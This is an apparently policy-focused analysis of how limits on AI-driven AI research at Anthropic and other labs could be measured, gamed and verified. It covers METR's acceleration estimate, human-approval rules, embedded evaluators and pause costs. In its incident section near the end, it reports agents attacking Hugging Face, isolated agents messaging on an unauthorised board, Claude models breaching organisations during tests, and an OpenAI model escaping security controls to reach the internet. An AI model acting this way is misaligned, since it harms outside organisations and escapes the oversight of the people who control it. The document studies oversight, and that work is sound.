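For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main public evidence is a version of Epoch's capabilities index that Anthropic maintains. It combines many test results into one score, much like the scale of Ho and colleagues. METR compared how fast that score had risen before and after October 2025:

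acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

The result was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic's pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. Team members disagreed about how to read the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

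METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so a regulator who tracked only FLOP would have missed it. The 80 per cent that METR attributes to AI is much less certain, and METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A better training method can evidently speed up progress without agents working more independently, so a limit on speed alone would restrict that kind of progress too.

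The estimate also varies with the method, from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR warns that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. If normal progress was a fifth faster than the earlier rate, the acceleration would be 1.6 instead of 1.9. The estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates have recently risen further and the index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. Using this ratio also means assuming that a one-point gain near the top of the scale is as large an advance as a one-point gain lower down, which nobody has shown.

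Outsiders cannot resolve these doubts, because Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report. McCandlish says that publishing this evidence would have risked showing others how to go faster. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

### Whether METR contradicts Anthropic

In September Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace. The numbers behind that report are close to those behind METR's finding two months later, though the two appear to conflict. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two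 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

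Part of the difference comes from timing. METR's estimate describes October and includes unreleased models, two of which finished training between August and October. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, which left out the newest models, reported a 1.7-fold acceleration. The cause of the acceleration matters too. METR's central estimates are that Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, which means AI alone had made it about 1.7 times as fast, not quite double.

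The September statement and METR's finding can therefore both be true, but Anthropic's public wording in August made a doubling sound more distant than its private estimate did. A legal limit set at exactly two would lead to the same kind of argument, because the company's right to continue its research would depend on which models and tests were used in the calculation.

### Human approval

Human approval can be measured without a scale, because a log shows whether a named person approved a code change, experiment or training run before it went ahead. Many software teams already keep such logs for code. But a log cannot show whether that person understood what they were approving.

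An engineer who reviews 200 lines of code in an hour spends 18 seconds on each. With eight times as much code to review in the same hour, each line gets about two seconds. Human review has already become the slowest step at Anthropic as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web. Companies will be tempted to relax their reviews, but a rule requiring human approval would depend on them.

People can approve fewer of an agent's actions and still keep control of it. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code more often let the agent act without approving each step, but also interrupted it more often. Someone who watches the agent and steps in when its work looks wrong may have more control than someone who approves hundreds of actions a day.

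### One company under different limits

The table gives an example limit for each measure. The first two are set at the same percentage to show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Measure | Anthropic's position | Illustrative limit | Would the limit bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code | Over 80 per cent, May 2026 | 50 per cent | Yes |
| Share of research that Claude leads | 26 per cent, August 2026 | 50 per cent | No, as of August |
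| Fully autonomous research | None measured, August 2026 | None | No |
| Time horizon | At least 16 hours, spring 2026 | 40 hours | METR's tasks cannot show this |
| Speed-up of progress | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8), October 2026 | 2 times | Unclear |
| Human approval | People remain in charge; no published approval rate | A person approves every training run | Probably not |

Limiting AI to writing 50 per cent of code would force Anthropic to change how nearly all its engineers work, but a 50 per cent limit on research led by Claude would have changed nothing in August. A ban on fully autonomous research would not have affected the company's recent acceleration either, which employees told METR came mainly from AI assistance. Such a ban would therefore probably do little to slow progress until agents begin to work alone.

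### Hard cases

The measures can diverge widely when an engineer accepts every suggestion from an agent. AI writes nearly all the code, so its share is close to 100 per cent, yet a person has approved every line. The rating on an autonomy scale depends on whether the assessor looks at the engineer's job title or at what the engineer does. If the engineer never rejects or changes anything, the agent is in effect working alone, and a sensible scale would rate it that way.

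An agent that tunes its own settings may write almost no code. It might rewrite its standing instructions, or test how strongly each example should adjust its parameters during further training. The change could be a single number in a configuration file, which would barely affect a count of lines written. A rule requiring human approval would catch the change only if it covered settings as well as code. A measure that misses this case has a serious flaw, because the case is close to the self-improvement that the scientists in Beijing wanted to forbid without human approval and help.

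A model that writes training data but no code scores zero on the share of code written by AI, even if it greatly influences its successor. It could write millions of practice problems and grade the answers, and engineers could then train the successor on this data using software they wrote by hand. An autonomy scale can cover this work if its list of tasks includes producing data. A measure of speed would capture the effect, but only after someone had trained and tested the new model.

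The rule could cover too much when an agent fixes a bug in training software. The agent may find the bug, write three lines of code and test them without help, which is highly autonomous work on developing a frontier model. If the bug had left the chips idle 10 per cent of the time, the fix would let the company do 11 per cent more training in the same period. But companies make fixes like this all the time, and few people would want a law to forbid them. A rule could exempt work that only restores software to its intended behaviour, although companies would then have a reason to describe improvements as fixes.

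An autonomy scale handles these four cases best, provided it covers data, settings and experiments as well as code, and assessors look at what people did. It also depends more on the assessor's judgement than the other measures do, so a company could contest almost any rating.

### Complying on paper

A company could most easily satisfy a human-approval rule by appointing an employee to approve whatever the agents propose. Its records would be complete and truthful, but the way it writes code would not change. The rule would be more effective if the law also required reviewers to explain important changes in their own words, or limited how much one person could approve in a day. Either requirement would slow the work, which is part of its purpose.

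A cap on the share of code that AI writes is nearly as easy to satisfy. A company whose agents write 800 lines for every 200 that people write could cut the agents' share from 80 to 50 per cent by merging another 600 lines that people had copied from old templates, without changing what the agents do. Employees could also submit an agent's work under their own names. If the limit used an autonomy scale instead, a company could have someone approve a short plan at the start of each project and then claim that a person had led it.

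A company could influence a measure of speed by choosing which tests to use or by leaving out its newest models. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that almost all public evidence on automated AI research comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. A time horizon is harder to manipulate if METR or another outside body tests the company's best model. But a limit on time horizon restricts what a model can do, not how the company uses it. A company could stay under the limit and still let agents write all its code by dividing the work into short enough tasks.

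## Checking compliance inside an AI company

Outsiders can't easily see how a company uses its models. A very large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but a company that breaks an autonomy limit may use no more chips or electricity than one that complies. The same agents, on the same chips, can repair a customer's web shop and then rewrite the training software for the next model. Code written by an agent might be legal if an engineer chose the new training method, but the same code might be a breach if the agent chose the method and the engineer heard about it a week later. An inspector has to find out who decided what, which requires access to the company's records and staff.

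### Records of work and computing power

A coding agent sends its requests to a model that runs on servers the company controls or rents. The company can therefore record every instruction the agent received, every file it changed and every program it started, along with the time and the person or program that gave the instruction. An inspector could use these records to reconstruct how a particular change was made. For example, a person probably made the choice if the instruction was to run one specific test, but an instruction to "make training faster" leaves the important choices to the agent.

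The records are less useful for decisions that people made away from their computers. Two researchers might settle a plan over lunch and then give the agent a vague instruction because it already has their notes. An inspector who read only the instruction would credit the agent with the researchers' idea.

Records of computing power could show how much went to each kind of research, and might expose a large undeclared project. Anthropic already keeps many such records. According to METR's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, the material it saw for its study of the company included training compute by research area, spending on agents over time, code changes across the company, and documents about research that agents had done on their own. METR used this material to estimate a speed-up for the whole company, but proving whether a particular model helped with a particular project would require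 much more detailed records.

The study also shows how incomplete access can mislead. METR's view of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times as the company supplied more detail. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant material as too sensitive, and staff interviews left out particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for METR and commenting on the work. That is a sensible way to study a willing company, but an inspector looking for a breach could not let the company select and prepare the evidence.

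### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September plan relies on "embedded evaluators", outsiders with permanent access to a company. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks.

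Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

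Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains. Only METR is in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without the company's approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier see the least, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report.

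McCandlish says in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that METR's two reports of 5 November came from separate work that began well before this arrangement. Anthropic had broader rights over those reports, because it could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, but some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. The embedded team does not appear to have published its own assessment yet, so it is too early to tell how narrow the agreed categories will be in practice.

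The ban on architecture details could make an autonomy limit much harder to check. Evaluators might see that an agent had worked on a project but not be allowed to see what it had designed, and a new model design is one of the most valuable contributions an agent could make to a successor.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that a team of six cannot audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of its time just keeping up. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes Anthropic's arrangement as exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Krell would also rather have it than not, so they mostly disagree about how much confidence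 six evaluators can justify.

Independence is another concern, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although NDTV notes that AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. In August METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, so it could manage financially without a company's goodwill, but it could not easily replace the access. According to CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

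Evaluators who know a company's secrets are also targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through an exposed connection. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator working with several companies would hold secrets from all of them, so each company has a legitimate reason to limit what it shares.

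### Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company complies with a stated standard. Most outside reviews of AI companies have been looser. METR, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots of evaluation procedures. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage people's work. METR thought this review came much closer to rigorous scrutiny, but acknowledged that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game them.

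METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* was more critical. It describes how Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. An outside reviewer can therefore find serious faults in a company's reasoning even when the company supplies the evidence.

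Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits before the science can support them. Companies rarely make structured claims about safety that someone could prove wrong, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar problem with OpenAI's proposals for regulation, which leave the measurement methods, the definitions of thresholds and the institutions that would do the assessing mostly undeveloped. An autonomy limit avoids part of this difficulty, because an auditor could determine whether a model had worked on its successor during a particular past fortnight without knowing how dangerous the model was.

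The law requires much less than Anthropic has offered. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is voluntary, and so is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, along with summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act will also require incident reports from January 2027. Neither law requires companies to have evaluators inside. In Europe, developers of models classed as posing systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission.

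These duties would seldom reveal a breach of an autonomy limit. An agent that quietly improved the next model might not harm or deceive anyone, so the company would have no incident to report. SB 53 could help in another way, because it requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. If a company wrote a waiting period into its framework, ignoring it could violate state law, though the company could still amend the framework.

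Companies have no duty to disclose most information about automated research, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which describes two bills in Congress that would change this. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require companies to report confidentially to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover any model that has shown, without prompting, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research, even if the company never releases it. Confidential reports would partly solve the problem of redactions, since officials could read what METR could not publish.

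Employees may be the only people who know that an approval was a formality or that a manager told a team to relabel its work. SB 53 protects staff from retaliation if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on a training team might not qualify and would then have to rely on general employment law. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. These protections are much stronger when the reported conduct is illegal, so an employee who reported a company for breaking a voluntary limit would take a greater risk. Fist and colleagues want Congress to pass further protections for whistleblowers.

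### Checking a 14-day wait

Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to work on its successors. Rediff reports that Sellitto thinks a waiting period would need some form of verification. An inspector arriving on day 15 would have to establish that the model had done no work on its successors, even though safety researchers had been free to use it throughout.

| What the inspector needs to know | Where to look | What could go wrong |
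|---|---|---|
| When training finished | Training logs and fingerprints of every saved copy | Staff used a nearly finished copy before the 14 days began |
| Who used the model | Server records of every request | Some of the chips running the model kept no records |
| What they used it for | Instructions to agents and project labels | Staff labelled capability work as safety work |
| What went into the successor | History of its code, data and settings | A person retyped the model's suggestion |

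The starting date is hard to define. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*, the wait covers the first 14 days after Anthropic trains a model. This leaves open whether researchers may use a copy saved the day before training ends, which would be almost as capable as the final one. The inspector should therefore ask for a list of all copies saved late in training and check how staff used each of them. The inspector would also have to repeat this work often. METR's study mentions three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express, so 14-day waits would have covered up to six weeks of that period.

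To check that the server records are complete, the inspector could compare them with the hours the chips were available. If the company ran the new model on 1,000 chips for the full 14 days, the chips were available for a total of 336,000 hours. If the recorded requests account for only 300,000 of those hours, the company has to explain the other 36,000, or about 11 per cent, which might be due to faults and idle time. The comparison works only if the inspector knows about every chip that ran the model, so monitoring the whole site would help.

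Sorting safety work from capability work takes more judgement. Researchers would normally label their own projects, since they know the work best, but they also have the most to gain from using the best model, which gives them a reason to mislabel their work. A company committee could check the labels, but it would have a similar incentive. Embedded evaluators are better placed to decide disputed cases, provided researchers must describe each project before it begins. Otherwise, researchers could fit the label to whatever the agents had done.

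Safety work often makes models more capable, so many projects would count as both safety and capabilities work. A safety team might use the new model to write harder tests for dangerous hacking skills, and another team could later train the successor on those tests. A security team might use the model to find weaknesses in the training software, and the repaired software might also run faster.

Anthropic's rule covers research "aimed at" improving future models, and a stated aim is difficult to disprove. A rule based on effects would be no easier to apply, because nobody would know whether a project had improved the successor until the company had trained and tested it. A stricter rule could bar anything the new model produced during the wait from the successor's code, data and settings, except safety fixes that an evaluator had approved individually. An inspector could check compliance from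 the history of changes, but useful safety work would reach the successor later.

An inspector could not examine every project, so the strength of the check depends on sampling. Suppose that researchers ran a very large number of tasks on the new model under the safety label and that 1 per cent were really capability work. If the inspector recognised only half of the mislabelled tasks on reading them, each randomly chosen task would have a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing a breach. A 95 per cent chance of finding at least one would take about 600 tasks, because

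1 − 0.995^600 ≈ 0.95

Reading through 600 tasks at half an hour each would take 300 hours. Six evaluators working 40 hours a week have 480 hours in a fortnight, so this check alone would take up nearly two-thirds of their time. They could save time by focusing on the tasks that used the most computing power, but a small task may contain the most valuable idea.

Even complete records would miss some breaches. A researcher could ask the new model how to improve its successor, remember the answer and give an older model the instructions. If Anthropic released the model to the public within the 14 days, staff could also use it through an ordinary customer account, and METR may not look at customer data. The inspector could be fairly confident that agents running on the new model had not written the successor's code or data, but could not rule out that someone had learned something useful from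 the new model.

The wait would be much easier to check if the company limited who could use the model, perhaps to named safety researchers working on separate servers with no connection to the successor's training software. The inspector could then check who had access and what left the servers, and would have far fewer tasks to sort. CNA reports that Anthropic has already postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, so such a restriction is practical, though it would also take the model away from people doing unrelated work.

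The inspector would also need the exact text of the promise, because companies revise voluntary commitments. In 2023 Anthropic said it would define its fourth level of safety precautions, ASL-4, by the time a model reached the third. When it released a third-level model in May 2025, it had dropped that requirement, and a spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The change appeared in a marked-up document on Anthropic's website, where few people would have noticed it. Anthropic later pointed out that its policy did contain general thresholds for ASL-4. A company that kept the right to edit its waiting period could change the rule to allow what would otherwise be a breach.

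### When approval becomes a signature

Human approval is a safeguard only if reviewers have time to understand the work. Suppose each engineer at a company used to add 100 lines of code a day, and colleagues reviewed it at 200 lines an hour. Each engineer would have spent half an hour a day on review. Anthropic reports an eightfold increase in code per engineer. With that increase, equally careful review would take four hours a day, which may be feasible because agents now do most of the writing. If output doubled again, review would fill an eight-hour day. Beyond that, people would have to read faster, skip some changes or let another model do the reading.

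Code review has already become the slowest step at Anthropic, which suggests that people there still do it. But even if they stopped reading carefully, the records would still show a name and a time beside every change.

An inspector could look at how long reviewers took and how often they refused or altered a change. A reviewer who approves 2,000 lines in four minutes cannot have read them. A low refusal rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean careless reviewers or agents that write good code. Planting faults in the code would help to tell the two apart. If reviewers caught all of 30 planted faults, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that they missed fewer than one in ten faults of that kind. Airports test security staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones, and somebody would have to make sure that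 none reached a working system.

It may be better to review each large training run closely than to review every line of code. A frontier developer starts few runs large enough to produce a new frontier model, so its senior researchers could spend days on each one. They could ask which alternatives the agents rejected, what data the agents added and what reasons there were to expect the run to work. But the researchers would still depend on the agents' account of the thousands of smaller choices behind the run. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more at Anthropic. As that happens, the people who approve a run will know less about it from their own work.

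Models can help review code and can read far more of it than people can. But if one model writes the code and another recommends approval, the person who signs off may add nothing. A reviewer could stay partly independent by using a model from a different developer and reading a random sample of the changes without a model's help.

### How late companies learned of the 2026 incidents

Companies have been slow to discover what their agents were doing, even when this affected other organisations. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

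OpenAI had plenty of evidence to work from. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take one person 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. Companies therefore need automatic monitoring to detect such behaviour as it happens, and people can investigate the alarms.

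Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some as far back as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed the earliest breaches more than three months after they happened, but may have known about them for some time before that. In August, METR reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no attacks on outsiders.

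The delays suggest that an autonomy limit would be hard to enforce. These agents attacked outside organisations, which had strong reasons to notice and complain. An agent that improved the next model during a waiting period would have no victim to complain, and the company might welcome the result. But both companies were monitoring for other things at the time. A developer legally required to track which model had worked on which project would presumably monitor for that. The incidents are better evidence of how companies supervised their agents in mid-2026 than of what careful monitoring could achieve.

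### Inspecting a company and finding a hidden data centre

An AI company is arguably easier to inspect than a secret data centre. Inspectors know where the company is, and it wants customers, investors and employees, so it cannot hide as a state project can. Agents also leave better records than human researchers do, because a company can keep every instruction it gives an agent and every action the agent takes, while conversations between scientists usually go unrecorded. These records could become more complete as agents take over more of the research, although a model's written reasoning does not always match its actual reasoning.

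METR's work at Anthropic supports the view that compliance is easier to check from inside a company. A few interviews and internal test scores revealed that Anthropic had unreleased models and was progressing faster than its public wording suggested. Six months of satellite images would have been a poor substitute. Resident evaluators could also follow up a suspicious record the same day, while an inspector of a foreign site might have to wait for diplomatic approval.

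The advantage depends on the company's cooperation. Anthropic invited METR in, decides which subjects are off limits and could presumably end the arrangement. A hostile company could switch off its logs, move sensitive research to a subsidiary or keep the evaluators busy with harmless documents. A government could reduce these risks by legally requiring complete records and treating missing ones as a breach, as MIRI's draft treats chips whose work inspectors cannot identify. Inspectors would then have a strong position inside the companies they know about, but no access to developers in other countries or to undiscovered projects.

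## Rivals, costs and legal powers

People who oppose either kind of limit most often argue that inspectors cannot reach every developer. If one company or country stops, its rivals may carry on and take the lead. Critics also say that limits would delay medical and scientific benefits, protect the largest firms, give officials too much power, and let progress build up that developers would release all at once when the limits ended.

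### Rivals who keep going

A single company has good reason to fear stopping alone. If OpenAI paused for a month today, Rodriguez explains, its competitors would get about a month ahead. A competitor that had fully automated its research might do several months' worth of work in the same time. Roughly,

ground lost = length of the pause × speed of the rival's research

where a speed of 1 is today's pace. A six-week pause costs six weeks of progress now, but it would cost 60 weeks if automation made the rival's research ten times as fast. Stopping alone is therefore cheapest before companies automate their research.

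According to Rodriguez, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it can relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Business Standard reports that OpenAI now wants common industry standards, so that companies that spend longer on testing do not lose out to faster ones.

A national law largely solves this problem among companies in one country, because it stops them all at once, but it doesn't bind rivals abroad. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei thinks American frontier models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, a six-week delay across the whole American industry would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of that lead. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, a 60-day waiting period causes a 126-day delay, which would use up between a third and two-thirds of the lead. A ban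 lasting several years would use up all of it, although Chinese companies would then have no stronger American models to learn from and would probably advance more slowly.

One argument for acting alone is that a country's own models may be the main danger. If developers cannot control superintelligence, a country gains nothing by building it first, and each developer that stops removes one possible source of disaster. This argument will not persuade people who are more afraid of a rival government using AI that it can control. The commentator Bill O'Reilly says President Trump has this fear and believes China would use AI to "dominate the world" (IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026)).

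Amodei also believes a company can change an industry by going first. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says rivals become much more interested in a practice after a few such conversations. He admits this works best for a leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The practices that spread this way may be the ones that require little sacrifice. The White House Accord advocates steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, but a company can admit evaluators without giving up a model.

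In June, Anthropic argued that a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had stopped, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The company suggested agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Tech Trenches dismissed the proposal as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival was sure to refuse. A conditional promise protects a company from rivals who exploit its restraint, but it also lets any one of them block the pause by refusing to join.

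Sanders similarly points out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and thinks the United States could do the same with China, the Associated Press reports. Talks on intermediate-range missiles began in 1981 and produced a treaty in 1987. A lead of six to twelve months would not last through negotiations that long, so a country that stopped first would need a faster agreement or a way to preserve its lead. Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. The restrictions might preserve the lead for longer, but they could also make China less willing to agree.

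### What the voluntary delays cost

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work on frontier models in 2026. OpenAI held back its largest training run in August. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got past security controls and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI says the September pause hurt its competitive position. That claim helps its case for rules that would bind competitors too.

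Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei says no security incident prompted the decision. Mathur says Anthropic has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company has paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse.

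Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical news post. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic gave up much, because the company released two new models on 9 November and its share price rose about 7 per cent on the day the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought.

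Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. But in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes Anthropic postponed something.

An earlier delay probably shrank the developer's lead more. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later estimated that the company lost a large part of its several-month lead as a result. This is the company's own estimate, but it fits the simple rule that a lead shrinks by about the length of the delay.

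These delays show that a frontier company can stop or postpone a large training run for weeks and stay in business. They are poor evidence of what a legal ban would cost, because each company chose when to stop and when to resume, while its rivals kept working. A ban would also stop domestic rivals, so a company would avoid most of its losses to them, but the whole industry would lose income from better models. Nobody knows whether investors would keep funding companies that could not train a better model for years. The delays are also weak evidence about enforcement, because a company has no reason to evade a pause that it can end whenever it likes.

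### Benefits that arrive late

Amodei began his career as a biologist and went into AI because he expected it to speed up medical research. AI's benefits are among his reasons for rejecting a complete stop. He also expects AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

Recent results suggest what faster progress might bring. In October Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight computing tasks. Some improved on published designs by a factor of ten or more, according to Business Standard. In November the company said that unreleased models had helped to find an algorithm that lowered its long-term confidence in two encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The algorithm poses no practical threat today. Such work can show that a weak standard needs replacing, but it could also help someone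 break one.

Rodriguez replies that existing models could still transform science and medicine, since nobody has come close to making full use of them. This answers both of Anthropic's examples, which involve models that already exist, but it doesn't address diseases that today's models cannot help cure.

How much people would lose depends on how long the limit lasted. Suppose, purely for illustration, that better models would prevent a million deaths a year. A one-year delay would then cost a million lives. To save as many lives as it cost, it would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people by

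1 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0125 per cent

or one chance in 8,000. A 30-year ban would have to reduce it by about 0.4 per cent. If the feared catastrophe would kill 10 million people instead, the one-year delay would need to make it 10 percentage points less likely.

The calculation counts only deaths and assumes that the world would get the same benefits later. It strongly favours delay for anyone who thinks that extinction is a serious possibility and that extra time would make it less likely. Someone who rejects either belief would see no benefit to offset the million deaths. A waiting period needs less justification because it would delay benefits by months, whereas MIRI's agreement could last for decades.

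### Large firms and powerful officials

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan depends entirely on the regulator. Freedom Bunker quotes his view that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but ignored the problem of aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks established firms with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out newcomers. A blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), adds that a pause would be convenient for a company whose existing products bring in billions of dollars. Trump drew the opposite conclusion in September, when he asked who had ever seen business leaders call for regulation that could bankrupt them (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*).

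The effect on competition depends on the type of limit. A compute cap that exempts existing models could protect the leaders for years. Under MIRI's draft, xAI could go on selling Grok 4, while a new company could use at most about one five-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute to train a competitor. The new company would have to wait for better training methods, which the draft would also restrict. Amodei's waiting period would do nearly the opposite, because it would slow only companies at the frontier and let others catch up.

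Exemptions for smaller firms can reduce the legal burden. Under the FRONTIER Act, any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish basic safety information. Only companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would face yearly audits. The heaviest duties would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. These figures come from the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the sponsors.

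Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer, but officials already have some of the power he fears. In June the Commerce Department temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models by issuing export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes this as an awkward use of export law. A law written for the purpose could require evidence, time limits and a court hearing. A numerical cap would leave officials even less discretion in individual cases, as long as they could not grant exemptions freely.

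### Progress saved up during a pause

If companies keep buying chips and improving their methods during a pause, they may be able to train a much better model as soon as it ends. The possible jump in effective training compute is

jump = (g × r)^t

where g is the yearly growth in the compute available for one run, r is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and t is the length of the pause in years. With fourfold growth in compute and threefold gains in efficiency, a complete two-year halt would save up a jump of 12², or 144 times. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, that is about four-fifths of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

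The jump occurs only if these inputs keep growing, developers can quickly turn them into a working model, and the government lifts the limit in one step. If a freeze on data centres stopped compute growth but research continued, the jump after two years would be 9-fold instead of 144-fold. If both stopped growing, there would be no jump.

A compute cap holds back less progress than a complete halt, because companies can still use better methods in runs below the cap. If the cap were set at the size of the largest existing run, only the growth in compute would go unused, which would amount to a factor of 16 after two years. A regulator could spread that increase over a year by doubling the cap every three months. A cap far below the frontier would hold back much more. If governments suddenly lifted MIRI's cap, companies with enough chips could immediately attempt runs 500 times larger than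 it had allowed.

The jump in capabilities after a pause on large training runs would usually take developers no further than they would have got without the pause. The danger is that they would get there in one step, with no intermediate models to learn from. Safety research during the pause might make up for that, especially if it produced better testing methods.

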